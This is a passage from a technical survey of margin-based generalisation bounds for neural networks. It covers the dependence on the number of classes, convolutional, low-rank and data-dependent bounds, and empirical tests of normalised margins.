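- If ‖A‖_F ≤ B, it is B·(Σ_j ‖z_j‖²)^{1/2}, with expectation at most √k·B·‖X‖.
- If the row lengths add up to at most b, it is b times the largest ‖z_j‖, with expectation at most b·‖X‖·(1 + √(2 ln k)).

The ramp loss has Lipschitz constant √2/γ in the Euclidean norm, so under the Frobenius limit the complexity term in the margin bound is 4√k·B‖X‖/(γn). In the running example, with B/γ = 20, ten classes and 50,000 inputs of length 1, the term is 1.13, compared with 3.6 from the sum over classes.

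A year before Maurer, Lei and colleagues proved a bound that grows as √k for the Crammer–Singer machine, and one that grows logarithmically in k under limits close to the one on the sum of row lengths. They used normal variables and David Slepian's comparison theorem. Maurer's proof avoids both that theorem and the logarithm of the sample size that can appear when converting between normal variables and random signs.

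A simpler inequality would have E sup_f ‖Σ_i ε_i f(x_i)‖ on the right, with one sign per example, as in the peeling proofs. Maurer shows that it cannot hold with any universal constant. Let the inputs be the n coordinate vectors, let A range over the matrices with spectral norm at most 1, and let h be the length of the score vector. For each draw of signs, choose A to be the diagonal matrix with a 1 wherever the sign is + and a 0 elsewhere. The signed sum of lengths is then the number of positive signs, which is n/2 on average. But ‖Σ_i ε_i Ax_i‖ is at most ‖Σ_i ε_i x_i‖ = √n for every allowed A.

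### Contraction in the largest-coordinate norm

Maurer's lemma uses the Euclidean norm, although the margin has a Lipschitz constant of 2 even in the largest-coordinate norm. Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, make use of this stronger property. Let Rad*(F_j) be the largest Rademacher complexity that F_j has on any n inputs. If the functions h_i have Lipschitz constant ρ in the largest-coordinate norm, and if β bounds all the scores and all the values h_i(f(x_i)), then

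Rad_S(h ∘ F) ≤ C·ρ·√k·R*·(ln(β/R*))^q, where R* = max_j Rad*(F_j).

Here h ∘ F is the class obtained by applying the h_i to the functions in F, and q can be any exponent above 3/2. The constant C depends on q.

The proof uses covering numbers and the fat-shattering dimension. Dudley's integral bounds the left-hand side by covers of h ∘ F. Such a cover consists of all combinations of elements from covers of each F_j on the sample in the largest-coordinate norm. If every score is within η of its approximation, every h_i is within ρη, so the rest of the argument doesn't involve the functions h_i. The size of the combined cover is the product of the sizes of the k covers, so its logarithm is at most k times the largest of their logarithms. Dudley's integral takes the square root of this logarithm, which turns the factor k into √k. The sum over classes instead adds k complexities after the square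 root.

The last step is to bound the covering numbers by Rademacher complexity. A theorem of Rudelson and Vershynin bounds the logarithm of the covering number of F_j by its fat-shattering dimension, up to logarithmic factors, and Rademacher complexity in turn bounds that dimension. If F_j fat-shatters D points at scale η/2, we can form a sample of size n by repeating each point n/D times. For each point, the random signs of its copies have a sum whose absolute value is at least √(n/(2D)) on average. Some function in F_j is at least η/2 above the point's level wherever this sum is positive and at least η/2 below it wherever the sum is negative. This gives Rad*(F_j) ≥ η·√(D/(8n)), so D is at most 8n·Rad*(F_j)²/η².

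The theorem uses the worst sample of size n instead of the actual one because the D points in the last step need not belong to the actual sample. Contraction inequalities usually keep the sample fixed, but Foster and Rakhlin show by an example that doing so here requires another factor of √k.

Let the inputs be the k coordinate vectors, each repeated n/k times. Each function in the class is defined by k signs σ_1, …, σ_k and multiplies the j-th coordinate of the input by σ_j. On the j-th coordinate vector, the outputs are σ_j in position j and 0 elsewhere, so the maximum of the k outputs is 1 if σ_j = 1 and 0 if σ_j = −1.

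The j-th output is nonzero on only n/k examples, and its Rademacher complexity is E|T|/n, where T is the sum of n/k random signs. The maximum can be set to 0 or 1 separately on each of the k groups. Each group then contributes T when T is positive and 0 otherwise, which is ½E|T| on average. Summing over the groups and dividing by n gives k·E|T|/(2n), which is k/2 times the complexity of a single output. With 10,000 examples and 100 classes, the complexity is 0.0008 for one output and 0.04 for the maximum.

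On the worst sample, all 10,000 inputs are the same coordinate vector and a single output has complexity 0.008, ten times as much. Multiplying this by √100 gives 0.08, which exceeds the 0.04. Maurer's lemma implies a bound of √2·k times the largest complexity of a single output on the actual sample. The bound can therefore use either the complexity on the actual sample with a factor of order k, or the complexity on the worst sample with a factor of order √k, up to logarithms.

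### One cover for all nk scores

Combining k separate covers still ignores that the rows of A share the bound ‖A‖_F ≤ B. Lei and colleagues instead treat the nk scores on the training set as values of a single linear function. They concatenate the rows of A into a vector w, so ‖w‖ = ‖A‖_F. For each example i and class j, they form an input with k blocks that has x_i in block j and zeros elsewhere. The inner product of w with this input is a_j·x_i, the score of class j on example i. The score matrices are therefore the values of the linear functions with ‖w‖ ≤ B at nk points, each of norm at most 1.

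The fat-shattering dimension of these functions is of order B²/η² at scale η, whatever the dimension and the number of points. The number of points enters the covering number only through a logarithm. After passing through the ramp loss, the cover satisfies

ln N_∞(ε) ≤ (64B²/(γ²ε²))·ln(4e·B·nk/(γε)),

except at very small scales ε. The number of classes appears only next to n inside the logarithm, and chaining keeps it there. For the Crammer–Singer machine, Lei and colleagues obtain a complexity term of

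(54·B/(γ√n))·(1 + (log₂(√2·n^{3/2}·k))^{3/2}).

The improvement in k comes with a much larger constant. The table gives the complexity terms for B/γ = 20 and 50,000 inputs of length 1.

| Classes | Sum over classes | Euclidean contraction | One cover for nk scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 691 |
| 1,000 | 358 | 11 | 957 |
| 1,000,000 | 357,771 | 358 | 1,407 |

The logarithmic bound is the largest of the three at ten classes, and it becomes smaller than the Euclidean contraction bound only at about 20 million classes, where both are vacuous. It also depends on the longest input, while the bound from Maurer's lemma depends on ‖X‖, which is smaller when most inputs are short.

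An experiment by Lei and colleagues suggests that the complexity itself may hardly depend on k. They took the inputs of ALOI, a dataset with 1,000 classes and 72,000 training examples, and merged the labels into between 10 and 500 classes. With the cross-entropy loss and a limit of 100 on ‖A‖_F, they drew 20 sets of random signs and searched for the classifier that best matched each set. The estimated complexity stayed between 0.785 and 0.83 for every number of classes. When they limited only the length of the longest row, the estimate grew like √k, as their theory predicts. The search can miss the best classifier, so the estimates may be too low, but it is hard to see why this would hide growth with k in one case and not the other.

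The next table compares how the complexity grows for different limits on A, leaving out logarithms and constants.

| Limit on A | Sum over classes | Euclidean contraction | Largest-coordinate norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every row at most a | k·a | k·a | √k·a |
| ‖A‖_F at most B | k·B | √k·B | B |
| Row lengths add up to at most b | k·b | b | b |

### The spectral bound's hidden dependence on k

The spectral-norm theorem of Bartlett and colleagues has no explicit factor of k, apart from the logarithm of the width, but it depends on k through the norms of the weights. For a linear classifier with M_1 = 0, R_A is ‖Aᵀ‖_{2,1}, the sum of the k row lengths. This sum is k·a if every row has length a, and √k·B if the rows have equal lengths and ‖A‖_F is fixed at B. The theorem therefore scales with k like the Euclidean column of the table, and this dependence is strong under the usual limits on A.

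*Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (Ledent, Mustafa et al., 2019) extends the use of a single cover for all class scores to deep networks. Its bound uses the Frobenius norm of the last layer's weight matrix instead of the (2,1) norm. The dependence on the number of classes k falls from k·a to √k·a when the rows of this matrix all have length a, and from √k to logarithmic in k when its Frobenius norm is fixed.

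The improvement comes from measuring a cover's error by the largest error in any one score. The matrix lemma of Bartlett and colleagues instead controls the total squared error over all nk scores. If every score is off by η, the square root of that total is √(nk)·η, although no margin is off by more than 2η. Ledent and colleagues cover the last layer in the largest-coordinate norm, using the block construction of Lei and colleagues.

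The product of spectral norms also depends implicitly on k. If all k rows of the last matrix are equal and have length a, its spectral norm is √k·a, which multiplies the terms of all the earlier layers. However, an error of length η in the last layer's input changes each score by at most a·η, and only the largest such change matters for the margin. The new bound therefore replaces the last layer's spectral norm with the length of its longest row. The fully connected version of the theorem is worse in two respects, since it has an additional factor of L and uses the length of the longest input in place of ‖X‖/√n.

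Ledent and colleagues argue that √k·a cannot improve unless the dependence on n gets worse, because the bound would then guarantee low test error for classifiers trained on fewer examples than there are classes. For example, suppose the inputs are k equally likely coordinate vectors, each belonging to its own class. For any such assignment of classes to inputs, some matrix A with rows of length 1 gives the assigned class a score of 1 and all others 0, so every margin is 1. If we train on n = k/2 examples, at least half of the inputs do not appear in the sample. One of these matrices classifies every training example correctly with margin 1 but assigns the wrong class to every unseen input, so its test error is at least ½.

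A uniform bound must hold for this matrix, so its complexity term can't be less than ½ when n = k/2 and a/γ = 1. A term of order √(k/n) satisfies this requirement, but one of order k^{1/4}/√n doesn't, because at n = k/2 it tends to zero as k grows. A term of order (k/n)^{1/4} also satisfies it, and grows more slowly with k than √(k/n) but also shrinks more slowly with n.

### The choice of loss

The logarithmic bounds depend on the loss as well as on the limit on A. A loss that involves many scores at once can change a lot when all of them change slightly. The loss in Jason Weston and Chris Watkins's support vector machine sums a penalty on v_y − v_j over all classes j, whereas the Crammer–Singer loss takes only the largest penalty. The Weston–Watkins loss has a Lipschitz constant of order k in the largest-coordinate norm, so every bound of Lei and colleagues for it grows at least linearly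 in k.

In the Euclidean analysis, the bound can depend less on k for other losses than for the ramp loss. The top-m loss, used when a prediction may name m classes, averages the m largest penalties. Lei and colleagues refine Maurer's lemma by treating the correct class's score separately from the other scores. For the top-m loss, this gives a factor of √(k/m) + 1, which does not grow with k if m is a fixed fraction of k. Maurer's original lemma gives √k, because the loss's overall Lipschitz constant, 1 + 1/√m, never falls below 1.

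Each bound concerns the average of its own loss, so these results do not rank the losses as training methods. In the experiments of Lei and colleagues, a Weston–Watkins classifier correctly labeled 91.00% of the MNIST test digits, and a classifier trained with cross-entropy 91.05%. On ALOI, which has 1,000 classes, the accuracies were 78.56% and 84.12%. The difference is larger on ALOI, but far smaller than the factor of k between the two bounds.

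### An example: modular addition

Modular addition, a common test task for theories of how networks generalise, shows why the difference between k and √k matters. For an odd number p, the input is a pair of whole numbers r and s between 0 and p − 1, and the correct class is the remainder of r + s after division by p. There are k = p classes and only p² possible inputs.

Suppose that the lower layers compute the cosine and sine of 2πω(r + s)/p for each frequency ω from 1 to (p − 1)/2, scaled so that the feature vector has length 1. Let the row for class c be the same vector with c in place of r + s. The score of class c is then the average of cos(2πω(r + s − c)/p) over all frequencies, which is 1 for the correct class and −1/(p − 1) for every other class. All rows have length 1 and all margins are p/(p − 1), just above 1. With a single frequency, the smallest margin would be at most 1 − cos(2π/p),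 which is 0.002 for p = 97.

With γ = 1 and a limit of 1 on each row, Euclidean contraction gives a complexity term of 4p/√n. This is still 4 when n reaches p², the number of different inputs, so the bound is vacuous. The spectral-norm theorem has the same problem, since the row lengths add up to p. In the largest-coordinate norm, the term is of order √(p/n), so the number of examples needed is of order p, both up to logarithms. For large p this is a small fraction of the table of all sums. It is also close to the minimum, because no uniform bound can fall below ½ with fewer than p/2 examples. This follows from the argument about unseen classes, which applies because there are only p different feature vectors and relabelling them does not change the margins.

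Assuming these features is generous, because they depend only on the remainder of r + s and leave little for the last layer to learn. A bound for the whole network must also include the complexity of the lower layers. Even for the last layer alone, with the constants of Lei and colleagues, the complexity term falls below 1 for some n ≤ p² only if p is larger than about 6.6 billion.

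## Bounds that use weight sharing, low rank and measured activations

Covers in the largest-coordinate norm improve how the bound treats the last layer. For the layers below, the spectral-norm theorem of Bartlett and colleagues still relies on worst-case quantities. It treats a convolutional layer as if every connection had its own weight, does not account for low rank in the weight matrices, and assumes that each layer stretches its input by the full spectral norm. Several later bounds keep the margin and the covering argument but replace one of these quantities with a smaller one, though each has a drawback.

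### Counting each filter once

A convolutional layer applies the same small weight vectors, called filters, at every position of an image. A layer that applies 64 filters to the 3 × 3 patches of a 32 × 32 colour image has 64·27 = 1,728 weights. The matrix for the whole operation has one row for each filter at each of the 1,024 positions. Ignoring the edges of the image, its row lengths add up to 1,024 times the sum of the filter lengths, and this inflated number enters R_A.

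Ledent and colleagues count each filter once. Let A_i now hold the filters of layer i, one per row, and let Ã_i be the matrix of the whole operation. For inputs of length at most 1, a simplified version of their complexity term is of order R/(γ√n), up to logarithms, where R^{2/3} = T_1^{2/3} + ⋯ + T_L^{2/3} and

T_i = √w_i · ‖A_iᵀ − M_iᵀ‖_{2,1} · ∏_{j≠i} ‖Ã_j‖_σ for i < L.

Here w_i is the number of positions left after pooling. The last layer has no factor √w_i and uses the Frobenius norm.

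The proof reuses the block construction that put all nk class scores into one linear function. Each combination of image, patch and filter becomes a separate data point, so the number of patches appears only inside a logarithm. The resulting cover bounds the largest error at any position. The next layer's spectral norm acts on the Euclidean norm of the error over all positions, which introduces the factor √w_i. Max-pooling never increases the largest error, so only the positions after pooling count. If 2 × 2 pooling follows the layer in the example, 256 positions remain and the factor is 16 instead of 1,024.

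The full theorem also replaces the Euclidean norm of a layer's whole input with the largest norm of any single patch. In an evenly bright 32 × 32 image, a 3 × 3 patch has about a tenth of the whole image's norm.

However, the bound has a larger constant, 2,048 instead of 72 in the versions with explicit constants, and it still contains the product of spectral norms. Ledent and colleagues tested it on artificial sequences of 1,000 or 4,000 symbols, whose class depended on short patterns in them. Dividing the margins by their complexity measure gave values several orders of magnitude larger than dividing by the older measure, and the new values depended much less on sequence length.

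### Counting weights

*Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks* (Long and Sedghi, 2019), released on the same day, gives a different solution that covers the weights instead of the outputs of each layer. Suppose that the initial matrices have spectral norm 1, the inputs have length at most 1, and the network has a single output. Let β_i be the spectral norm of the change in Ã_i during training, and β the sum of the β_i.

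Changing one layer by a spectral distance Δ moves the output by at most Δ·∏(1 + β_j), which is at most e^β·Δ. Two networks whose layers differ by a total of γ·e^{−β}·ε therefore have ramp losses within ε of each other. A network with p weights, counting each filter once, is a point in p-dimensional space, and (3β/r)^p balls of radius r are enough to cover a ball of radius β there. Setting r = γ·e^{−β}·ε gives

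ln N_∞(ε) ≤ p·(β + ln(3β/(γε))).

The bound on the product of spectral norms, e^β, is now inside a logarithm and contributes only β. For β ≥ 5, the gap between test and training loss is at most of order

√((p·(β + ln(1/γ)) + ln(1/δ))/n).

Long and Sedghi also prove a version without the square root, which is better when the training loss is close to zero and p·β is well below n.

Their example shows how large the gain can be. Each layer starts as the identity, and training adds 1/k² to every weight of its k × k filters. With ten layers, three channels, 3 × 3 filters and 32 × 32 images, each layer ends with spectral norm 4. The table gives the factor in front of 1/√n for γ = 1, without constants and logarithms.

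| Bound | Factor |
|---|---|
| Spectral-norm theorem on the full matrices | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Each filter counted once | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
| Counting weights | 156 |

This network has only 810 weights, which favours a bound based on the number of weights p. With 512 channels it would have 23.6 million, and √(p/n) alone would be 22 for n = 50,000 examples. A norm-based bound can still be small for such a network if training has barely moved the weights. Counting weights therefore gives smaller bounds for deep networks with few weights and large spectral norms, while using norms gives smaller bounds for very wide networks that stay close to their starting point.

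Ledent and colleagues object that the parameter-counting bound stays at √(p/n) even for weights arbitrarily close to their initial values. This is true of the formula above, but Long and Sedghi's theorem has another version for β < 5, of order (β/γ)·√(p/n), which goes to zero as β does. Norm-based bounds still have the advantage in that regime, because a fully connected layer that changes by a matrix D satisfies ‖Dᵀ‖_{2,1} ≤ √p·‖D‖_σ.

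Long and Sedghi trained ten-layer convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10. The generalisation gap hardly changed as p grew, while the distance from the initial weights fell, and the gap increased with the product of p and this distance. The constant in their theorem is unspecified, so the experiment tests how the bound scales with these quantities but not its numerical value.

The two kinds of bound are closer than they look. Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, derive both from Maurey's lemma. The lemma approximates a layer by an average of T pieces chosen from 2p, where T is ‖X‖²b²/ε² rounded up and b limits a (2,1) norm of the filters. As before, there are at most (2p)^T such averages. There are also at most (1 + T)^{2p}, because each piece appears between 0 and T times. Hence

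ln N(ε) ≤ min(T·ln(2p), 2p·ln(1 + T)).

For the layer with a million weights from the covering proof, T is 10,000 at a root-mean-square accuracy of 0.1. The norm-based expression is then 145,000, and the one based on the number of weights is 18 million. At an accuracy of 0.001, T is 100 million, and the expressions are 1.5 billion and 37 million, respectively. The norm-based expression is therefore smaller only at coarse scales. Graf and colleagues also cover sums of functions, which extends the argument to residual networks.

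### Replacing spectral norms by measurements on the data

The covering proof uses spectral norms to bound the length of each layer's input and the amount by which later layers stretch an error. On real data, both can be far smaller than the product of spectral norms allows. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, replace the product with the length of the activation vector at each layer and the spectral norm of the Jacobian between each pair of layers, both measured on the training examples. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the later layer's output with respect to the earlier layer's output.

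We cannot simply restrict the class to networks whose measurements are small on the training set, because uniform convergence requires a class chosen before seeing the data. Wei and Ma move the conditions into the loss. For a measured quantity z with limit κ, define a soft indicator that is 1 for z ≤ κ, falls linearly, and reaches 0 at z = 2κ. The augmented loss is

1 − (1 − ramp loss) · (product of all the soft indicators).

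If the ramp loss on an example is 0.2 and every condition holds, the augmented loss is also 0.2. The augmented loss rises to 0.6 if one Jacobian norm is 1.5κ, and to 1 if that norm is 2κ. The augmented loss is never below the ramp loss, so a bound on its expected value also bounds the test error. The two losses agree on the training set if we set the limits at the measured values. The hypothesis class still does not depend on the data.

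The augmentation also makes the loss easy to cover, because the augmented loss is constant where activations or Jacobians are too large, so approximation errors there don't change it. It uses indicators for the Jacobians between all pairs of layers, which keep every partial product of Jacobians bounded. Wei and Ma first considered indicators only for the derivatives of the final loss with respect to each layer, but this does not work directly, because each derivative is a product of many layers' Jacobians and can itself change quickly.

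Let t be the longest activation vector or input on the training set and J the largest Jacobian norm, both at least 1. If the smallest training margin is γ > 0, a simplified version of the theorem bounds the test error by

((J/γ + L³J²)·t·(1 + Σ_i ‖A_iᵀ‖_{2,1}^{2/3})^{3/2} + L²J·(1 + Σ_i ‖A_i‖_{1,1}^{2/3})^{3/2})/√n + L·√(ln(1/δ)/n),

up to constants and logarithms, where ‖A‖_{1,1} is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The depth now enters as a polynomial. But a polynomial can also be large. With ten layers L³ is 1,000, about the same as the product of ten spectral norms of 2, and no increase in the margin reduces that term. The full theorem has separate terms for each pair of layers and is tighter.

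The main drawback is that the activation function must have a Lipschitz derivative, which excludes the ReLU because its slope jumps at zero. For ReLU networks, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter had proved a similar bound that contains the inverse of the smallest input to any ReLU, and they found this inverse to be large in practice. Measuring only activation lengths avoids the problem because lengths change continuously even in ReLU networks. The convolutional theorem of Ledent and colleagues takes this approach and still uses spectral norms for the later layers.

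Wei and Ma also penalised large Jacobians of the margin while training a 16-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The penalty lowered the test error from 5.98% to 5.46% with a low learning rate, from 10.44% to 8.25% without data augmentation, and from 6.20% to 5.57% with layer normalisation in place of batch normalisation. All three settings had higher test errors than the standard one, which reached 4.43% without the penalty. The results suggest that Jacobians matter for test error, but the experiments did not measure the size of the bound.

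### The all-layer margin

In a deep network, a bound has to divide the output margin M by some measure of scale, and most of the difficulties so far come from choosing that measure. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, change the margin instead. Write the network as a composition of layers f_L ∘ ⋯ ∘ f_1, and add a perturbation u_i after each one:

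h_1 = f_1(x) + u_1·‖x‖, and h_i = f_i(h_{i−1}) + u_i·‖h_{i−1}‖ for i > 1.

The all-layer margin m(x, y) is the smallest value of √(‖u_1‖² + ⋯ + ‖u_L‖²) for which the perturbed network misclassifies x. It is zero if the network already misclassifies x.

For a single-layer linear classifier, m is M/(√2·‖x‖), because the nearest tie in score space is M/√2 away. With more layers, m measures how robust the prediction is to simultaneous errors in all of them, while M depends only on the final scores.

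This definition makes the proof short. Suppose that another network has layers f̂_i with ‖f_i(h) − f̂_i(h)‖ ≤ ε_i·‖h‖ for every h. If perturbations u_1, …, u_L make the first network misclassify x, then adding (f_i(h_{i−1}) − f̂_i(h_{i−1}))/‖h_{i−1}‖ to each u_i gives the second network the same activations, so it also misclassifies x. The two all-layer margins therefore differ by at most √(ε_1² + ⋯ + ε_L²). No product of spectral norms appears, because the added perturbations cancel each layer's error before the next layer is applied.

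If the i-th layer has covers with ln N(ε) ≤ C_i²/ε² in this sense, the best division of the error among the layers gives covers of the all-layer margin with ln N(ε) ≤ (C_1 + ⋯ + C_L)²/ε². With high probability, every network with no training errors then satisfies

test error ≤ (C_1 + ⋯ + C_L)/√n · √(average of 1/m² over the training set)

up to constants, a factor of (ln n)² and a term of order (ln(1/δ) + ln n)/n. The average replaces the usual share of examples below a margin level. Generalised versions use higher powers of 1/m and can shrink faster than 1/√n.

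The covers must approximate each layer at every input, not only on the sample, so C_i is at least as large as the corresponding quantity for a cover on the sample. The all-layer margin is also hard to compute exactly, because it requires a search over perturbations of all the layers.

The all-layer margin can also shrink exponentially with depth. Take a network without activation functions whose first L − 1 layers keep the first coordinate of a two-dimensional input and double the second, and whose last layer outputs the first coordinate. On the input (1, 0), the output is 1 at any depth. A perturbation of size s to the second coordinate after the first layer grows to 2^{L−2}·s by layer L − 1. This doesn't change the output directly, but it lengthens the activation vector, and the definition of the all-layer margin multiplies the last layer's perturbation by that length. Two perturbations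 of size 2^{−(L−2)/2}, one after the first layer and one at the last, are therefore enough to bring the output to zero. At 22 layers, the all-layer margin is at most 0.0014, although the output margin has not changed.

The growth comes from a large Jacobian between the layers. Wei and Ma show that when Jacobians, activation lengths and output margins are all moderate on the training data, 1/m is at most a polynomial in these quantities. They also prove a ReLU version without the inverse inputs that were a problem in Nagarajan and Kolter's bound, and a version for test error under adversarial attack. Training to increase the all-layer margin reduced both ordinary and adversarial test error for residual networks on CIFAR images.

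### Low rank

A W × W matrix of rank r has only about 2Wr free parameters, but neither the spectral norm nor a count of its W² entries reflects this. Trained matrices are also rarely of exactly low rank. They tend to have a few large singular values and many small ones. The Schatten quasi-norms describe this situation. For an index q > 0 and singular values σ_1, σ_2, …, let

‖A‖_{S,q}^q = σ_1^q + σ_2^q + ⋯.

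At q = 2 this is the squared Frobenius norm, and as q approaches 0 it approaches the rank. (For q < 1 the triangle inequality fails, hence "quasi".)

Weight decay naturally leads to small values of q. When a matrix A is written as a product of L factors with large enough inner dimensions, the smallest possible sum of the factors' squared Frobenius norms is L·‖A‖_{S,q}^q with q = 2/L. For a single number a > 0, this minimum is reached when every factor equals a^{1/L}. Weight decay on a deep linear network therefore favours products of low rank. Similar effects occur in networks with activations under certain conditions.

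*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* turns this into a margin bound by splitting each matrix at a threshold τ on its singular values. Let b be a limit on ‖A‖_{S,q}. At most (b/τ)^q singular values exceed τ, so the part above the threshold has low rank, and the proof covers it by counting parameters. The part below the threshold has a squared Frobenius norm of at most τ²·min(m, d) for an m × d matrix, and the proof covers it with a norm-based argument. For inputs of length at most 1, the best τ gives

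ln N_∞(ε) ≤ (m + d)·(b/ε)^{2q/(q+2)}, up to constants and logarithms.

As q approaches 0, the power of 1/ε disappears and only the parameter count (m + d)·rank(A) remains. Larger q lowers the contribution of small singular values but makes the bound depend more on norms.

For a whole network, let W_i be the width of layer i, with W_0 = d, and let G be the length of the longest input times the product of all the ρ_i‖A_i‖_σ. With the same q in every layer, the gap between test and training loss is at most of order

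(L/γ)^{q/(q+2)} · √((L/n)·Σ_i G^{2q/(q+2)} · (‖A_i − M_i‖_{S,q}^q/‖A_i‖_σ^q)^{2/(q+2)} · (W_i + W_{i−1})^{1+q/(q+2)}),

up to logarithms, plus terms of order √(L³/n) and √(ln(1/δ)/n). The bound holds for all q between 0 and 2 at once, so we can choose the best q after training, even separately for each layer.

The next table shows the trade-off for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with ten singular values of 1 and 990 of 0.001. The network has ten layers, each with such a weight matrix, and M_i = 0, G = 1 and γ = 1. The last column is the layer's term in the sum, multiplied by (2L/γ)^{2q/(q+2)} to include the factor in front of the root.

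| q | Sum of σ_i^q | Contribution of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2.0 million |
| 0.5 | 41 | 0.59 million |
| 1 | 11 | 0.92 million |
| 2 | 10 | 5.7 million |

The matrix has full rank, so q = 0 counts all its parameters. At q = 0.5 the small singular values add little, and the matrix's contribution falls by a factor of more than three. Multiplying by L for the outer factor and by L again for the ten layers still gives a requirement of about 59 million examples, before constants and logarithms.

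If the rank is exactly r in every layer, q = 0 is the best choice, and the number of examples needed is of order W·r·L². Plain parameter counting gives W²·L². One factor of L comes from the number of layers, and the other from the logarithm of the product of spectral norms, which can grow in proportion to L. For W = 1,000, r = 10 and L = 10, these are 1 million and 100 million. The low-rank bound does not contain the constant C_1^L found in the chain-rule bound of Pinto and colleagues, but 1 million examples is still 20 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

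The bound retains some dependence on the width for every q, so it does not reduce to the spectral-norm theorem at q = 2. It usually works better with M_i = 0 than with the initial weights, because the ratio approaches the rank of A_i only when M_i = 0. In a convolutional version, the number of positions enters as w_i^{q/(q+2)}, which equals 1 at q = 0. Another version uses loss augmentation to replace the spectral norms of the layers before layer i with measured activation lengths. This often gave substantially smaller bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

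### Average slope instead of worst-case slope

Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2023), in *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*, replace the weights in the bound with the network's geometric complexity. This is the average over the inputs of ‖∇f(x)‖_F², where ∇f(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the k scores with respect to the input. For a linear network f(x) = Ax, it is ‖A‖_F². Computing the geometric complexity requires no information about the layers, and regions without data do not affect it.

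The bound assumes that the inputs satisfy a Poincaré inequality, which means that the variance of any function is at most a constant ρ times its average squared slope. Normal distributions satisfy it, but distributions whose inputs lie in separate clusters do not. For networks with geometric complexity at most a_1 and a mean score vector of length at most a_2, the theorem states a complexity term of

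36·√(kπ)·(a_2 + √(a_1ρ/δ))/(γn).

This bound cannot hold for arbitrary architectures, as stated. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed in three dimensions and the labels are fair coin flips between two classes. A large enough ReLU network can output zero everywhere except for a narrow spike at each training input that produces the right label with a margin of 2. A spike of radius r has slopes of order 1/r in a volume of order r³, so it adds only about r to the geometric complexity. Narrow enough spikes make a_1 and a_2 as small as we like. The bound then falls to the confidence term, but the test error is ½. Replacing 1/n with the more usual 1/√n would not help. A correct theorem needs a restriction that rules out such spikes, such as a limit on the Lipschitz constant.

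The evidence for geometric complexity is therefore empirical. Munn and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with true and random labels. During training, the geometric complexity rose and fell with the gap between test and training error, and dividing it by the margin removed its growth from epoch to epoch.

### Transformers

In a transformer, each attention layer replaces every vector in a sequence with a weighted average over the whole sequence, where the weights are the softmax of a list of scores. If every score changes by at most η, the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most η, so an average of vectors of norm at most B moves by at most ηB, however long the sequence is. A cover in the largest-coordinate norm can therefore pass through the softmax without a factor for the sequence length, much as it passes through the ramp loss without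 a factor of k. There are both norm-based and parameter-counting bounds for transformers.

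## What the bounds say about trained networks

For deep networks, the bounds above are far greater than 1 at realistic sample sizes. They could still be informative if networks with smaller bounds had smaller test errors. The paper that introduced the spectral-norm theorem tested this on a handful of networks, with encouraging results. Later studies of thousands of networks found much less agreement between the bounds and the test errors.

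### Normalised margins in the 2017 experiments

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and also on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random labels. They used plain stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 and switched off weight decay, batch normalisation and all other regularisation, so that differences between runs would come mainly from the data.

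For each trained network, they divided every training margin by R_A·‖X‖/n. The reason for this choice becomes clear if we set the margin level in their theorem to γ = t·R_A·‖X‖/n. Apart from the confidence term, the bound is then

(share of training examples with normalised margin at most t) + c/t,

where c collects the constants and logarithms. The weights now matter only through the distribution of the normalised margins. If one network has a smaller share of margins below every t than another of the same width and sample size, its bound is lower.

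After normalisation, the margins on CIFAR-10 were clearly smaller for random labels than for true ones, although the raw margins had looked similar. Normalised margins were far larger on MNIST, where many methods reach a test error of about 1%, than on CIFAR-10. With random labels on both datasets, they were slightly smaller on MNIST. CIFAR-100 looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, which fits the unregularised network's high test error on CIFAR-100.

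The product of the spectral norms kept growing during training, even after the gap between test and training error had levelled off. Dividing the product by the margin removed this growth, and the distribution of normalised margins settled while the weights kept growing. Weight decay did not visibly shift the distribution.

These results support using the normalised margin to rank datasets by difficulty. The bound itself is too large to be a useful limit on test error, because c/t is below 1 only if t exceeds c. In the worked three-layer example, c was about 5,900 and no normalised margin could exceed about 6.

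The ranking also depends on how one trains the network. Graf and colleagues found that the layers' Lipschitz constants and distances from their initial weights tend to be larger on harder datasets. By limiting both quantities in an 18-layer residual network, they could lower its complexity substantially with little effect on its error, and roughly the same limit worked for easy and hard datasets. So some of the extra complexity that a network acquires on a harder dataset is unnecessary.

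### Margins as predictors of test error

Boosting had already given a reason to doubt that larger margins mean lower test error. In 1999, Leo Breiman designed a boosting algorithm, arc-gv, that gave uniformly larger training margins than the standard AdaBoost but a higher test error. *On Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks* (Zhu, Huang and Yao, 2018), a version of the paper on the scaling problem discussed earlier, reports similar failures in deep learning.

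They trained networks with five convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 after scrambling 10% of the labels, so that long training would eventually raise the test error. They divided the margins by an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, leaving out the correction factor in R_A. With 50 channels per layer, or 92,610 weights, the test error began to rise after about 10 epochs (passes through the training data). The large normalised margins began to shrink at about the same epoch, while the small ones kept growing. One could therefore have chosen a good time to stop using only the training data.

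With 400 channels and 5.8 million weights, the test error rose in much the same way, but all the margins grew throughout training, so the rise could not be predicted from them. Zhu and colleagues call the change from growing to shrinking margins a phase transition. Whether it occurred depended on both the network and the data. It occurred in the 400-channel network on CIFAR-100, and in an 18-layer residual network on Mini-ImageNet but not on CIFAR-100.

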